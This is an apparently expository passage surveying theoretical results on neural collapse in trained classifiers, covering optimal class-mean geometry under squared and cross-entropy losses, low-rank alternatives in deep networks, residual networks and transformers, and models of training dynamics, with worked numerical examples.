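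Mixon and colleagues used the squared loss without weight decay. Many solutions besides the collapsed ones then reach zero loss, because moving features in a direction that W maps to zero doesn't change the scores. Their simulations approached collapse when started from very small values, so the outcome depended on the path of training. With weight decay on both the weights and the features, every solution with the lowest loss is collapsed.

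### Collapse under the squared loss

Let H be the p × Cn matrix whose columns are the feature vectors, and Y the C × Cn matrix of target vectors. Suppose that p is at least C and that the last layer has no bias. The model minimises

(1/(2Cn))‖WH − Y‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖² + (λ/2)‖H‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ is now the strength of weight decay.

When W is fixed, all examples of a class have the same target, so each feature vector h solves the same problem, which is to make Wh close to the target while keeping h short. The penalty on length gives this problem exactly one solution, so all n feature vectors in the class are equal, which is NC1. They also have no component in any direction that W maps to zero, since such a component would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The features therefore span at most C dimensions, even if p is 512.

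To find the arrangement of the class means, it helps to replace the two penalties by one penalty on the output matrix Z = WH. For single numbers with z = wh, the quantity ½(w² + h²) is never less than |z|, and it equals |z| when w and h have the same size. Matrices obey the same rule for each singular value. Among all ways of writing Z as a product WH, the smallest possible value of ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) is the sum of the singular values of Z, known as the nuclear norm and written ‖Z‖_*. After multiplication by Cn, the problem becomes

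minimise ½‖Z − Y‖² + λCn‖Z‖_*

Each row of Y has n ones and the rest zeros, and no two rows have a one in the same column. The rows are therefore perpendicular with length √n, so Y has C singular values, all equal to √n. The best Z keeps the singular vectors of Y and changes only the singular values. Each new value s minimises ½(s − √n)² + λCns, which gives

s = √n − λCn

or zero if this is negative.

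With C = 10, n = 100 and λ = 0.001, every singular value shrinks from 10 to 9. Z is then 0.9Y, so the network gives the correct class a score of 0.9 and every other class a score of 0. The factorisation with the smallest penalty divides each singular value evenly between W and H, which makes HᵀH equal to ZᵀZ/9, or 0.09YᵀY. The entries of HᵀH are the inner products between feature vectors, and they equal 0.09 for two examples of the same class and 0 for examples of different classes. The class means are therefore perpendicular and have length 0.3. The same calculation for W gives perpendicular classifier vectors of length 3, each pointing along its class mean, which satisfies NC3. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* gives the general solution, with separate penalties for W and H. If λ were 0.01 or more in this example, every singular value would shrink to zero and the network would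 give every class a score of 0.

Ten perpendicular class means span ten dimensions. Adding a bias without weight decay reduces this to nine, because the bias can supply the average target, 0.1 for every class, without a penalty. W and H then only have to fit the centred label matrix, which has nine singular values of 10 and one of zero. The nonzero singular values shrink from 10 to 9, as before. The inner products become 0.081 within a class and −0.009 between classes, so the cosine between two class means is −1/9, and the means form a simplex ETF centred on the origin.

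### Collapse under cross-entropy

Cross-entropy leads to the simplex ETF even without a bias, because adding the same number to all C scores doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting the average classifier vector from every classifier vector therefore doesn't change the fit but lowers the penalty. At the minimum, the classifier vectors sum to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions, and the features lie in the same span.

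Zhihui Zhu and colleagues proved in 2021 that collapse is optimal in this model, as Garrod and Keating recount in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024). A short version of the argument uses the nuclear norm. For a given average margin a between the correct score and the wrong ones, the loss is at least log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−a)), with equality only when all the margins are equal. The average margin is at most ‖Z‖_*/((C − 1)√n). For any given nuclear norm, only a multiple of the centred label matrix attains both bounds, and its factorisation with the smallest penalty is a simplex ETF with NC1 and NC3.

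For the same ten-class example, the common margin a minimises log(1 + 9e^(−a)) + 0.09a, where the second term comes from weight decay. The solution is a ≈ 4.5, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.91.

The 2021 analysis also showed that this model has no poor local minima. Every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle from which the loss curves downward in some direction. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at a global minimum, although the analysis does not establish how long that takes.

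### Unequal classes and too few dimensions

The argument for the symmetric arrangement requires classes of equal size, though the argument for NC1 does not. With n_c examples in class c and N examples in all, the singular values of Y are √n_c, and training with the squared loss and no bias shrinks each by λN. Suppose that five classes have 180 examples each, five have 20, and λ is 0.005, so the reduction is 5. The large classes' singular values fall from 13.4 to 8.4, and the small classes' fall from 4.5 to zero. All examples of the five small classes then have a feature vector of zero, so the classifier cannot tell these classes apart.

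This is the squared-loss counterpart of minority collapse under cross-entropy. It happens because a rare class contributes little to the average loss, while separate feature and classifier vectors for it still add to the penalty. With λ = 0.001, all ten classes would keep perpendicular means, but the correct class's score would be 0.93 for examples of the large classes and 0.78 for those of the small ones.

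The simplex ETF is also impossible when C exceeds p + 1. Gao and colleagues proved that, under conditions on the training parameters, cross-entropy training in the unconstrained features model still collapses features onto their classifier vectors in this case. As weight decay becomes very weak and the vectors grow, the classifier vectors approach an arrangement in which the largest cosine between any two is as small as possible. The closest pair determines the arrangement because a pair's contribution to the loss shrinks exponentially with the margin. If the vectors have squared length 20, a pair at cosine 0 contributes about e^(−20) to the loss, while a pair at cosine 0.5 contributes e^(−10), about 22,000 times as much.

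Gao and colleagues call this arrangement a Grassmannian frame, but the usual definition of that term, which they also quote, minimises the largest absolute cosine between vectors. The two arrangements can differ. For four classes in a plane, their theorem gives the corners of a square, where opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. A Grassmannian frame in the usual sense would place the four vectors along lines 45 degrees apart.

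The squared loss, by contrast, can be minimized without spreading the classes evenly. Without a bias, when the features are limited to p < C dimensions, the best solution keeps p of the C equal singular values and drops the rest, and the loss is the same whichever are dropped. One such solution fits p classes well and maps all the others to zero.

### Restoring the data and the earlier layers

The main objection to the unconstrained features model is that a real network's features cannot vary independently. All training images share the same weights, so changing one image's features usually changes others too. Weight decay also acts on the weights, and the weights needed to produce a given set of features depend on the images. The model contains no images, so it predicts the same collapse for correct and shuffled labels. It also predicts that no trace of finer classes remains, whereas Yang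 and colleagues found ten clear subclusters in a network trained on five merged CIFAR-10 classes.

*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* restores part of this dependence by adding a penalty (β/(2Cn))‖H − H₀‖², where H₀ is a fixed set of features from an earlier layer. A large β means that little processing separates the two layers. The paper proves that the optimised features have less within-class variation, relative to between-class variation, than H₀. This matches the gradual decline with depth that He and Su measured. Versions of the model with several free-standing layers instead predict complete collapse in every layer.

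The ten-class example shows how uneven the decline can be. With W held at its earlier solution and β set to 10, one step multiplies a deviation from the class mean by β/(β + 10), or one half, in the directions that affect the scores, and by β/(β + 1), or about 0.91, in all other directions. H₀ is still an arbitrary set of points, though, and the penalty is only a stand-in for a real layer.

Other work proves collapse for complete networks trained on actual data. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* analyses a three-layer network with an infinitely wide first hidden layer and a linear last layer, trained with the squared loss. At any point where both the loss and the gradient are small, and W is not close to singular, the features are approximately

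H = W⁺Y

up to a constant factor, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. Examples with the same label have the same column in Y, so their features nearly coincide. The error in this approximation depends on the remaining loss and gradient. The theorem therefore applies wherever training nearly stops with a good fit, and not only at the global minimum. It assumes weight decay, a smooth, bounded activation function and an added term that represents noise, and it establishes only NC1.

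*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula differently, for deep networks that end in at least two linear layers. If such a network fits the labels closely, any scatter in the last-layer features must lie mostly in directions that the final weight matrix maps to zero. Weight decay makes adjacent linear layers "balanced", meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ ≈ W₁W₁ᵀ for a layer W₁ followed by W₂. The output of W₁ then has almost no component in the directions that W₂ maps to zero, so almost no scatter can remain.

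Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces both the close fit and the balance, given a suitable starting point and small enough weight decay and learning rate. The proof requires the first layer to have at least as many units as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10), far more than in the networks where researchers have measured collapse. The team's own experiments used networks of ordinary size, so collapse probably doesn't require this width.

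The formula H = W⁺Y also explains why NC2 is harder to prove than NC1. Same-class features coincide whatever W is, but the class means are perpendicular and equally long only if the singular values of W are all equal. A long series of balanced linear layers brings these values closer together. For example, if the largest singular value of the layers' product is 100 times the smallest, the ratio within each layer is 10 with two balanced layers and about 1.6 with ten.

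Jacot and colleagues prove that the ratio for the whole product stays bounded near a global minimum, and derive a related guarantee for networks that remain stable at large learning rates. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding linear layers brought the class means closer to perpendicular but had no clear effect on NC1. Most classifiers have only one linear layer at the end, so this result does not fully explain their symmetry.

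### From collapsed features to low-rank weights

Collapse also limits the rank of the weights in later layers. In *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) start from a stationary point, where weight decay exactly cancels the gradient of the loss. Each weight matrix is therefore a multiple of its own loss gradient. One training example contributes a matrix of rank one to this gradient, the product of the error signal and the features entering the layer. If all examples of a class have identical features at some earlier layer, they contribute the same matrix. The total gradient then has a rank of at most C, the number of classes, and so does the weight matrix. In a ten-class network, a 512 × 512 weight matrix after a fully collapsed layer could have a rank of at most ten.

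For incomplete collapse, they prove that the distance between a weight matrix and the nearest matrix of rank K is at most

(M/λ) × the variance within K clusters of an earlier layer's features and labels

where M measures how strongly the gradient bends as the features change. Halving the variance halves the bound, and halving the weight decay doubles it if M stays the same. The clusters need not be the classes, so the result also covers networks with surviving subclusters. It applies to ordinary feedforward networks with a smooth enough loss and activation, and it does not depend on NC2. However, M may be very large in practice, which would make the bound uninformative.

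This theorem assumes small within-class variation and derives low-rank weights from it. Zangrando and colleagues also argue that the variation should vanish. They prove that zero variation in every hidden layer is optimal under certain architectural constraints. They then prove that a path of falling loss connects almost any network that fits the data to a collapsed one, though gradient descent may not follow that path.

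### Solutions with fewer dimensions than collapse

Weight decay favours low rank, and in deep networks it can favour a lower rank than that of neural collapse. This is because a plain layer needs weights even to pass features on unchanged. Preserving r directions requires r singular values of one, which adds λr/2 to the penalty. A network with several such layers therefore has a smaller penalty if it can classify using fewer directions.

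With m weight matrices after the free features, and no activation functions between them, the smallest total penalty for an output matrix Z is

½(m + 1)λ × Σ sᵢ^(2/(m+1))

where the sᵢ are the nonzero singular values of Z. For m = 1 this is λ times the nuclear norm. As m grows, the exponent approaches zero and every nonzero singular value costs almost the same, whatever its size. With nine matrices, for instance, a singular value of 9 contributes only 1.55 times as much as a singular value of 1. The penalty then comes close to counting dimensions.

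Whether a network can use fewer dimensions than in collapse depends on the loss. Under the squared loss, the output has to approximate the label matrix Y, which has rank C, and the rank of a linear network's output can't exceed the rank of any of its layers. Collapse therefore remains optimal in the deep linear model if weight decay is weak enough, as Garrod and Keating note in their paper on low-dimensional spectra, citing a 2023 proof by Dang and colleagues. Cross-entropy only requires the correct class to have the highest score, which is possible in two dimensions for any number of classes.

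In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse*, Garrod and Keating compare the simplex ETF with a solution that groups the classes into pairs. Each pair has its own axis, with one class at each end, so ten classes need five dimensions. The table below uses the penalty formula to compare the relative penalties for ten classes, with each arrangement scaled to have the same smallest margin. The last column is for classes spaced evenly around a circle.

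| Weight matrices after the features | Simplex ETF, 9 dimensions | Opposite pairs, 5 dimensions | Circle, 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

The simplex ETF has the smallest weight-decay penalty of the three only when there is a single weight matrix. The pairs also fit the labels slightly better, because the margin between the two classes in a pair is twice the margin between classes in different pairs. Garrod and Keating prove that collapse is never the global minimum of this model with two weight matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes. If weight decay weakens fast enough as depth increases, at most two singular values of the best output remain significant relative to its overall size. If weight decay stays constant, the best output eventually shrinks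 to zero.

The squared loss allows a similar saving once the layers have ReLU activations, because a ReLU can raise the rank of its input. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) constructs a solution that uses this. With ten classes, each class gets a different pair of points from a set of five. In the middle layers, each class activates only the units for its two points, so the class means span five dimensions. Just before the last ReLU, each pair has its own unit. Up to scale, the unit's value is −2 for the class with that pair, 0 for classes that share one point with it, and +2 for classes that share none. The matrix of these values still has rank five. The ReLU changes each −2 to 0, which raises the rank to ten, enough for the last layer to fit all ten labels.

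Súkeník and colleagues prove that this construction has a lower loss than deep neural collapse when there are three weight matrices and at least ten classes, or at least four matrices and at least six classes. With at least four matrices, the advantage grows with the number of classes, C. With five, the ratio of the construction's loss to that of collapse falls roughly as C^(−1/6). The proof compares collapse only with this construction, so the true minimum may be lower still. For cross-entropy loss and ReLU layers, Garrod and Keating prove that collapse is not optimal when there are at least ten classes and at least five matrices, under a technical assumption about the global mean.

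NC1 still holds in these models. Súkeník and colleagues prove that every global minimum of their ReLU model has identical last-layer features within each class. But the symmetric arrangement of class means does not hold, even in the last layer. In their ten-class construction, the cosine between two class means is 1/3 if the classes' pairs share a point and 0 otherwise.

Low-rank solutions also appear in trained networks. Súkeník and colleagues attached five fully connected layers to a ResNet-20 and trained it with ordinary weight decay on all the weights. The class means in the third of these layers had a rank of 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST. All the networks satisfied NC1, and training on MNIST produced the five-point construction. But the weight decay was high (0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for MNIST), and on CIFAR-10 the rank fell below ten only at such values. Garrod and Keating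 trained similar networks with cross-entropy and linear final layers, penalising only these layers and the features entering them. The outputs had four significant singular values on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10.

### Why collapse appears anyway

If lower-rank solutions have a lower loss, it is puzzling that so many measured networks have approximately C − 1 dimensions. Garrod and Keating show that gradient descent can settle at collapse even when collapse is not the global minimum. When weight decay is weak, their deep linear model has collapsed solutions with zero gradient and no negative Hessian eigenvalues. These are either local minima or flat saddles, both of which are hard for gradient descent to leave. In the model with one weight matrix, by contrast, every stationary point other than a global minimum has a direction of downward curvature.

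Wide networks also have more weight settings that produce collapse. Many combinations of weights give the same output because the intermediate features can be rotated freely, and this freedom grows with the rank of the output. Garrod and Keating divide the dimension of the set of parameters that produces collapse by the dimension of the set that produces a given solution of rank r. As the layers become wider, this ratio rises towards (C − 1)/r, which is 9/5 for ten classes arranged in opposite pairs. In narrow networks the ratio can be below one.

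Weaker weight decay reduces the penalty for using extra dimensions, so the gap in loss between collapse and the best solution disappears as the weight decay strength λ approaches zero. Garrod and Keating find that the curvatures of the two kinds of solution shrink at the same rate, so flatness does not explain why training would end in collapse.

Their simulations agree with this account. In a model with ten classes and two weight matrices, some runs ended at collapse and others at the pairs, which had a lower loss. Collapse became more frequent with wider layers and weaker weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues found the same two trends in their ReLU model, so widening the layers could raise the final loss.

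Garrod and Keating acknowledge that the argument from width is only heuristic. A high-dimensional set of solutions can still attract few starting points, and low-rank solutions continue to appear in networks wide enough that collapsed solutions form the larger set. A full explanation has to follow training from its starting point. However, theorems that derive the Hessian from collapsed features apply whenever training reaches collapse, whether or not a better solution exists.

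### Deep residual networks and transformers

Skip connections remove much of the bias towards lower rank, because a residual block with zero weights passes all its features on unchanged. Adding such blocks doesn't increase the penalty for keeping nine dimensions.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) uses this property to justify the unconstrained features model for these two architectures. The argument divides a large change into many small ones. Suppose a chain of blocks must multiply a number by 10, and each block multiplies it by 1 + x. With one block, x must be 9, and the squared weight is 81. With ten blocks, x is 0.26 in each, and the squared weights add up to 0.67. With a hundred blocks, the total is only 0.054. A very deep residual network can therefore move its training features almost anywhere with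 very little total squared weight, so only the last layer's weights add substantially to the penalty.

The paper proves that the global minima of such networks approach those of an unconstrained features model as the depth increases. The features in this model have a fixed length, because the networks normalise them before the last layer. The model's minima are fully collapsed under both cross-entropy and squared loss. The networks' distance from collapse falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks. The theorem requires every training image to be distinct or, for a transformer, every context to have only one correct label, which is not the case in ordinary language-model training.

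The proof constructs a network that moves the training examples one at a time, with a separate group of blocks for each, so CIFAR-10 would need at least 50,000 blocks. Real networks move all their examples at once. Súkeník and colleagues expect this to be more efficient, so collapse may emerge at a much smaller depth. They used cross-entropy to train networks with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of film reviews. The measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 improved with depth, although the team excluded runs that had not converged because of unstable training.

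The result is weaker for standard residual blocks, which contain two weight matrices instead of one. Such a block changes its input in proportion to the product of two weights, so a change of a/L requires each weight to be about √(a/L). The squared weights of all L blocks then sum to a constant instead of vanishing as L grows. Súkeník and colleagues therefore prove collapse only if weight decay inside the blocks becomes weaker as the network gets deeper. They also give a dataset on which the best solution under constant weight decay never reaches collapse. How far from collapse that solution is in general remains open.

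## Theory of the path training takes

To follow training from its starting point, theorists usually look for a few quantities with effective dynamics, meaning that their rates of change depend only on their own current values. The loss alone usually doesn't have this property, because two networks with the same loss can have different gradients and improve at different speeds.

### Growth from small weights

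The simplest example is a network that multiplies two numbers, w and h, to produce an output a = wh. If the target is s and the loss is ½(s − wh)², gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) gives

dw/dt = (s − wh)h and dh/dt = (s − wh)w

If w and h start equal, they stay equal, and the output follows an equation of its own:

da/dt = 2a(s − a), so a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

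where a₀ is the starting output. With s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the output reaches half its target at t = ½ ln 999, or about 3.45. It needs 2.4 units of time to reach 0.1, and then only 2.2 more to go from 0.1 to 0.9. The start is slow because the gradient of each number is proportional to the other, and both are small. A model with a single weight, dθ/dt = s − θ, has no such delay and is halfway there at t = 0.69.

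If the labels provide no signal, s is zero and the equation becomes da/dt = −2a². By t = 3.45 the output has fallen only from 0.001 to 0.00099. Directions without label signal therefore do not grow, and they disappear only if weight decay shrinks them.

The same curve describes the training of a linear network with two weight matrices. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published this solution in 2013, and Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) recount it in *Position*. It splits the network into independent modes, one for each singular value s of the correlation matrix between inputs and targets. The solution assumes small starting weights and whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It is exact only if the singular vectors of the weights match those of the correlation matrix from the start.

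Modes of different strengths grow one after another, the strongest first. If two modes have strengths of 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its target at t = 1.90, when the weaker one has reached only 4 per cent of its target.

The unconstrained features model is a network of this kind, with the features H as its first weight matrix and a separate input for each training example. With balanced classes, the label matrix Y has C singular values equal to √n, or C − 1 of them once a bias has absorbed the average label. All the modes then have the same strength and grow together if they start at the same size. In the earlier unbalanced example, with 180 images in each large class and 20 in each small one, the strengths are 13.4 and 4.5. If all the modes start at 0.001, those for the large classes are halfway to their targets when those for the small classes have reached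 0.5 per cent of theirs. The number of dimensions in use can therefore change during training even if it ends at the same value.

This order also depends on the optimiser. The optimiser Muon, in idealised form, sets every nonzero singular value of a gradient matrix to one. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that the modes still evolve independently under Muon, given whitened inputs and aligned starting weights of matching size. The two factors of each mode then grow at a constant speed that does not depend on s, so the modes grow in parallel. Noise from small batches restores the sequential order.

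### Why small weights lead to collapse

Small starting weights also limit the rank of the features. Under gradient flow, WᵀW − HHᵀ stays constant because both products change at the same rate. If W and H start near zero, HHᵀ stays close to WᵀW, which has a rank of at most C. Nam and colleagues use this balance in an informal derivation of neural collapse.

With free features and no bias, the derivation takes only a few steps. Once training fits the labels, WH = Y, and therefore

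YᵀY = HᵀWᵀWH ≈ HᵀHHᵀH = (HᵀH)²

The entries of YᵀY are one for two examples of the same class and zero otherwise. The square root of YᵀY is YᵀY/√n, and HᵀH must be close to this matrix, so features of the same class nearly coincide and features of different classes are nearly perpendicular. Small starting weights are enough to balance adjacent layers here, whereas Jacot and colleagues relied on weight decay.

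The argument assumes that training reaches zero loss. To derive the symmetric arrangement of class means (NC2), it also assumes free features, which are optimized directly rather than computed from inputs. In a two-layer linear network with real input data, balanced layers and a perfect fit still imply that features collapse to their class means (NC1), but they don't imply NC2.

### The flow of Mixon, Parshall and Pi

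Mixon and colleagues studied how free features move from a small random start under the squared loss, with a bias and no weight decay. While W and H are small, their product is much smaller still, so the team dropped it from the error. The remaining equations are linear and have an exact solution. The bias quickly approaches 1/C for every class, and the rest of the starting values split into four parts:

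| Part of W and H | Number of dimensions | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Features that match their class's classifier vector, with vectors summing to zero | p(C − 1) | Grows as e^(√n t) |
| The same with the features' signs reversed | p(C − 1) | Shrinks as e^(−√n t) |
| A vector shared by all classes | 2p | Changes by a factor of at most e^(1/(C√n)) |
| Differences between examples of the same class | pC(n − 1) | Stays constant |

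With ten classes, 100 examples per class and 512 feature dimensions, the growing part has 4,608 of the 517,120 dimensions. If all entries start at about the same size, this part initially contributes 0.9 per cent of the total squared length. By t = 0.7 its length has grown about 1,100-fold and is roughly 100 times that of the rest. The approximation is accurate up to this time only if the starting values are small enough that the product WH is still negligible.

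The features do not contract towards their class means in this early phase. The means move apart while the scatter stays the same size, which is enough to lower the NC1 ratio. Contraction begins once W has grown. In the full model, the deviation of an example from its class mean obeys

d(h − μ_c)/dt = −WᵀW(h − μ_c)

At the end of training, WᵀW has C − 1 eigenvalues equal to √n, and the rest are zero. Deviations therefore shrink exponentially in the C − 1 directions that affect the scores and remain in all the others. With 512 feature dimensions and ten classes, scatter disappears in nine directions and remains in the other 503, where the NC1 ratio does not measure it.

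Mixon and colleagues then restored the dropped product and found a set of states that the exact gradient flow never leaves. In this set, every feature vector equals its class's classifier vector divided by √n, the classifier vectors sum to zero, and all entries of the bias are equal. Each eigenvalue g of WWᵀ then follows

dg/dt = 2g(√n − g)

which is the earlier S-shaped curve with s = √n. Every positive eigenvalue approaches √n, and every zero eigenvalue stays at zero. Training from this set therefore reaches collapse if W starts with a rank of C − 1. If a ten-class model starts with a rank of five, it keeps only five dimensions, and its loss settles at four-ninths of its value at zero weights.

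A random W almost always has enough rank, but a random start does not lie in this set. The linear solution shows that training from small starting values first moves close to the set. The evidence for the rest of the path is a simulation with three classes, three examples per class and 15 feature dimensions. Gradient descent stayed near the set throughout, and closer when it started from smaller values. Mixon and colleagues left the proof for this part of the path as an open question.

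Inside the set, the singular vectors of W never change, so the whole path lies in a space of C − 1 dimensions. If the singular values also start equal, the path is a straight line. This is the path of W and the features, not of the weights in a real network's earlier layers.

### The central path

The classifier and the features both move during training, but the classifier is much easier to optimise. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, use this to remove W from the problem. For any set of features, there is one best least-squares classifier, W_LS. They split the squared loss into three terms, which without weight decay are:

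- the deviation term, half the average squared difference between the scores from the actual classifier and those from W_LS;
- the scatter term, half the average squared spread of the W_LS scores around their class averages;
- the means term, half the average squared error of the W_LS scores at the class means.

The central path is the set of states where the deviation term is zero, so the classifier is optimal for the current features.

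Han and colleagues measured the three terms in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on five ten-class image datasets. From an early epoch onwards, the scatter term was the largest and the deviation term was negligible by comparison. ResNet and DenseNet on STL-10 were the outliers, with slower or inconsistent progress towards collapse. Han and colleagues suggest that the larger STL-10 images made optimisation harder. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, on which the squared loss needs additional scaling to work well.

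These measurements show that the actual classifier gives nearly the same scores as the best one. The two classifiers' weights need not be close, because weights acting on directions in which the features barely vary have little effect on the deviation term. The means term also fell faster than the other two terms, so late in training the deviation may not be small compared with it.

### Motion along the central path

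On the central path without weight decay, applying an invertible linear map to all the features does not change the predictions, because the best classifier adjusts to undo it. Han and colleagues therefore rescale the features so that the within-class covariance is always the identity matrix. All that matters then is the signal-to-noise matrix, Σ_W^(−1/2)M, where the columns of M are the centred class means. It has C − 1 nonzero singular values ω_j, which measure how far apart the classes are relative to the scatter. The loss becomes

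L = ½ Σ_j 1/(C + ω_j²)

Under gradient flow with continual rescaling, the singular vectors stay fixed and each singular value moves independently:

dω_j/dt = ω_j / (n(C + ω_j²)²)

The solution is

n(C² ln ω_j + Cω_j² + ω_j⁴/4) = t + a_j

where a_j depends on the starting value. As t grows, the fourth-power term dominates and the difference between the constants a_j becomes unimportant. All the ω_j grow without limit, which corresponds to NC1, and their ratios approach one, which corresponds to NC2.

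For example, suppose two singular values in a ten-class problem start at 1 and 2. When the smaller one reaches 10, the larger one is about 10.1. The classes keep separating, but more and more slowly. In the rescaled features, the NC1 ratio is Σ_j 1/ω_j², which eventually falls as 1/√t, so the total training time must quadruple for the ratio to halve.

The formulas also explain why the means term fell fastest. For each singular value, the scatter term is ω_j²/C times as large as the means term, so the means term becomes relatively small whenever the classes separate. The means term can vanish even if the class means are not arranged symmetrically. If the scatter is zero and the centred means span C − 1 dimensions, W_LS fits the means perfectly, whatever their lengths and angles. The term's rapid fall therefore does not necessarily mean that networks arrange the class means first and compress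 the scatter afterwards, which is how Han and colleagues interpret it.

The exact solution assumes free features, a zero global mean, no weight decay and continual rescaling. Continual rescaling is the strongest assumption, because ordinary training does not reset the within-class covariance after every step, and the theory does not describe how the actual covariance changes. The rescaled class means provably approach a simplex ETF, but the original means have the same shape only if the within-class scatter is equally large in every direction of their span.

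*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* drops the rescaling and the assumptions that the global mean is zero and that there is no weight decay. It proves that within-class variability still decreases along the central path, but does not give a closed formula for the motion.

*Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* replaces free features with an assumption about the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly a gradient step on one example affects the outputs for another. The paper assumes that this effect is stronger within classes than between them, and derives the phases of training under the squared loss. This approach accounts for the rest of the network, but the assumption already contains much of the class structure that a complete theory would have to explain.

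### Cross-entropy dynamics

Under the squared loss, the modes can grow independently. Cross-entropy couples them, because each class probability depends on all the scores. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, found special starting points from which a few quantities still describe the whole path. Their model has free features, balanced classes and no weight decay, and the number of classes, C, must be a power of two.

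The starting singular vectors come from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. With this choice, each class's scores are a rearrangement of any other class's scores, and converting scores to probabilities preserves this pattern, so the singular vectors stay fixed during training. If W and H also start with equal singular values, training changes only the C − 1 nontrivial singular values of the score matrix.

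With four classes, let these values be a₁, a₂ and a₃, suitably scaled. The margins between the correct score and the three wrong ones are

x₁ = 2(a₁ + a₃), x₂ = 2(a₂ + a₃), x₃ = 2(a₁ + a₂)

and the first singular value follows

da₁/dt = 2a₁(e^(−x₁) + e^(−x₃)) / (1 + e^(−x₁) + e^(−x₂) + e^(−x₃))

The equations for a₂ and a₃ have the same form. A value grows faster if it contributes to the smallest margins, because those margins have the largest exponentials. At (1, 1, 0.1), for example, the third value grows at 1.7 times the percentage rate of the other two.

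Garrod and colleagues prove that if all C − 1 values start above zero, their shares of the total become equal, which is neural collapse. They do this by showing that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares to the current shares, which measures how much the two differ, falls throughout training. As in the model of Mixon and colleagues, any of the C − 1 values that starts at zero stays there.

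With two or four classes, the squared distance between the current shares and equal shares always falls during training, but with eight or more it can rise. Garrod and colleagues simulated eight classes with four values starting at 1 and three at 0.001. After a brief drop, the distance increased for the rest of the simulation. The model was approaching a state with fewer dimensions and unequal shares, which it would later have to leave because the distance must eventually fall to zero.

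Leaving such a state can take a very long time because cross-entropy gradients shrink exponentially as the margins grow. In the four-class model with three equal values, raising each from 1 to 3 slows their growth by a factor of about 940. A finite training run could therefore end near a lower-rank state, even though the theorem guarantees collapse in the limit.

Small random starting weights make this unlikely. Garrod and colleagues prove that, if the feature space is wide, such weights produce a score matrix close to a simplex ETF early in training. For ten classes and 512 dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts that the nine leading singular values at this stage are between roughly 0.75 and 1.3 times their average. This spread is far smaller than the thousandfold differences in the eight-class example.

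In simulations with four classes and random initialization, the singular vectors aligned first, while the loss stayed almost flat. The singular values then grew much as the special solution predicts. The match was worse with 16 classes. The special solution therefore describes the training path well when there are few classes, but the convergence proof covers only initializations with the Hadamard structure.

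### Summary statistics of SGD

Gradient flow leaves out the noise of SGD. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) include this noise in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* by following a fixed number of summary statistics as the number of parameters goes to infinity. Typical statistics are the component of a weight vector along a class mean and the squared length of the remaining part. They study online SGD, which uses each example only once.

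Let u be one of these statistics, L̄ the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, and V the covariance of the gradient noise. Measuring time so that one unit contains 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the average rate of change of u is approximately

−⟨∇L̄, ∇u⟩ + (η/2) tr(V∇²u)

The description closes if, in the limit, this expression and the size of the random fluctuations depend on the parameters only through the chosen statistics. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on smoothness and noise, the statistics then follow a differential equation, which may include a random term.

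The second part of the expression is the effect of noise. If u is the squared length of the parameters, this part equals η tr(V), which is about ηd when each coordinate has noise of variance one. It is negligible only if η is much smaller than 1/d. At learning rates of order 1/d, the noise changes the equations even when the statistics follow a smooth, non-random path.

One example is the recovery of a hidden unit vector v from noisy matrices with signal-to-noise ratio ρ. Two statistics are enough: the component m of the estimate along v and the squared length r² of the rest. For η = 1/d, they follow

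dm/dt = 4m(ρ − m² − r²) and dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − 1)

The noise keeps r² near one. If ρ is below one, m goes to zero and the estimate contains no information about v. If ρ is 1.2, m² approaches 0.2, so only a sixth of the estimate's squared length lies along v. With a much smaller learning rate, r² would vanish and the estimate would point exactly along v.

Two numbers thus describe training completely, although five-sixths of the estimate's squared length lies outside the useful direction and can spread over the other d − 1 directions. A small number of summary statistics does not imply that the parameters stay in a small subspace, because one statistic can summarise motion in thousands of directions.

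The number of statistics also need not be close to C − 1. For a network with two hidden units trained on two Gaussian clusters, Ben Arous and colleagues use seven: the two output weights, the components of the two first-layer weight vectors along the class mean, and the three inner products among the remaining parts of those vectors. With 100 hidden units, the same list would contain 5,250 statistics. For a problem with four clusters and two labels, they use 22.

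These equations also predict that half of the random starts in the two-cluster problem first approach a poor classifier. In the four-cluster problem, training converges to a poor classifier with probability 29/32, but this probability goes to zero as the number of hidden units grows.

This theory describes a network's actual parameters under noisy training, without treating the features as free variables, but it assumes simple data and small networks. It also does not cover the terminal phase of training, because it studies online SGD, which never reuses an example.

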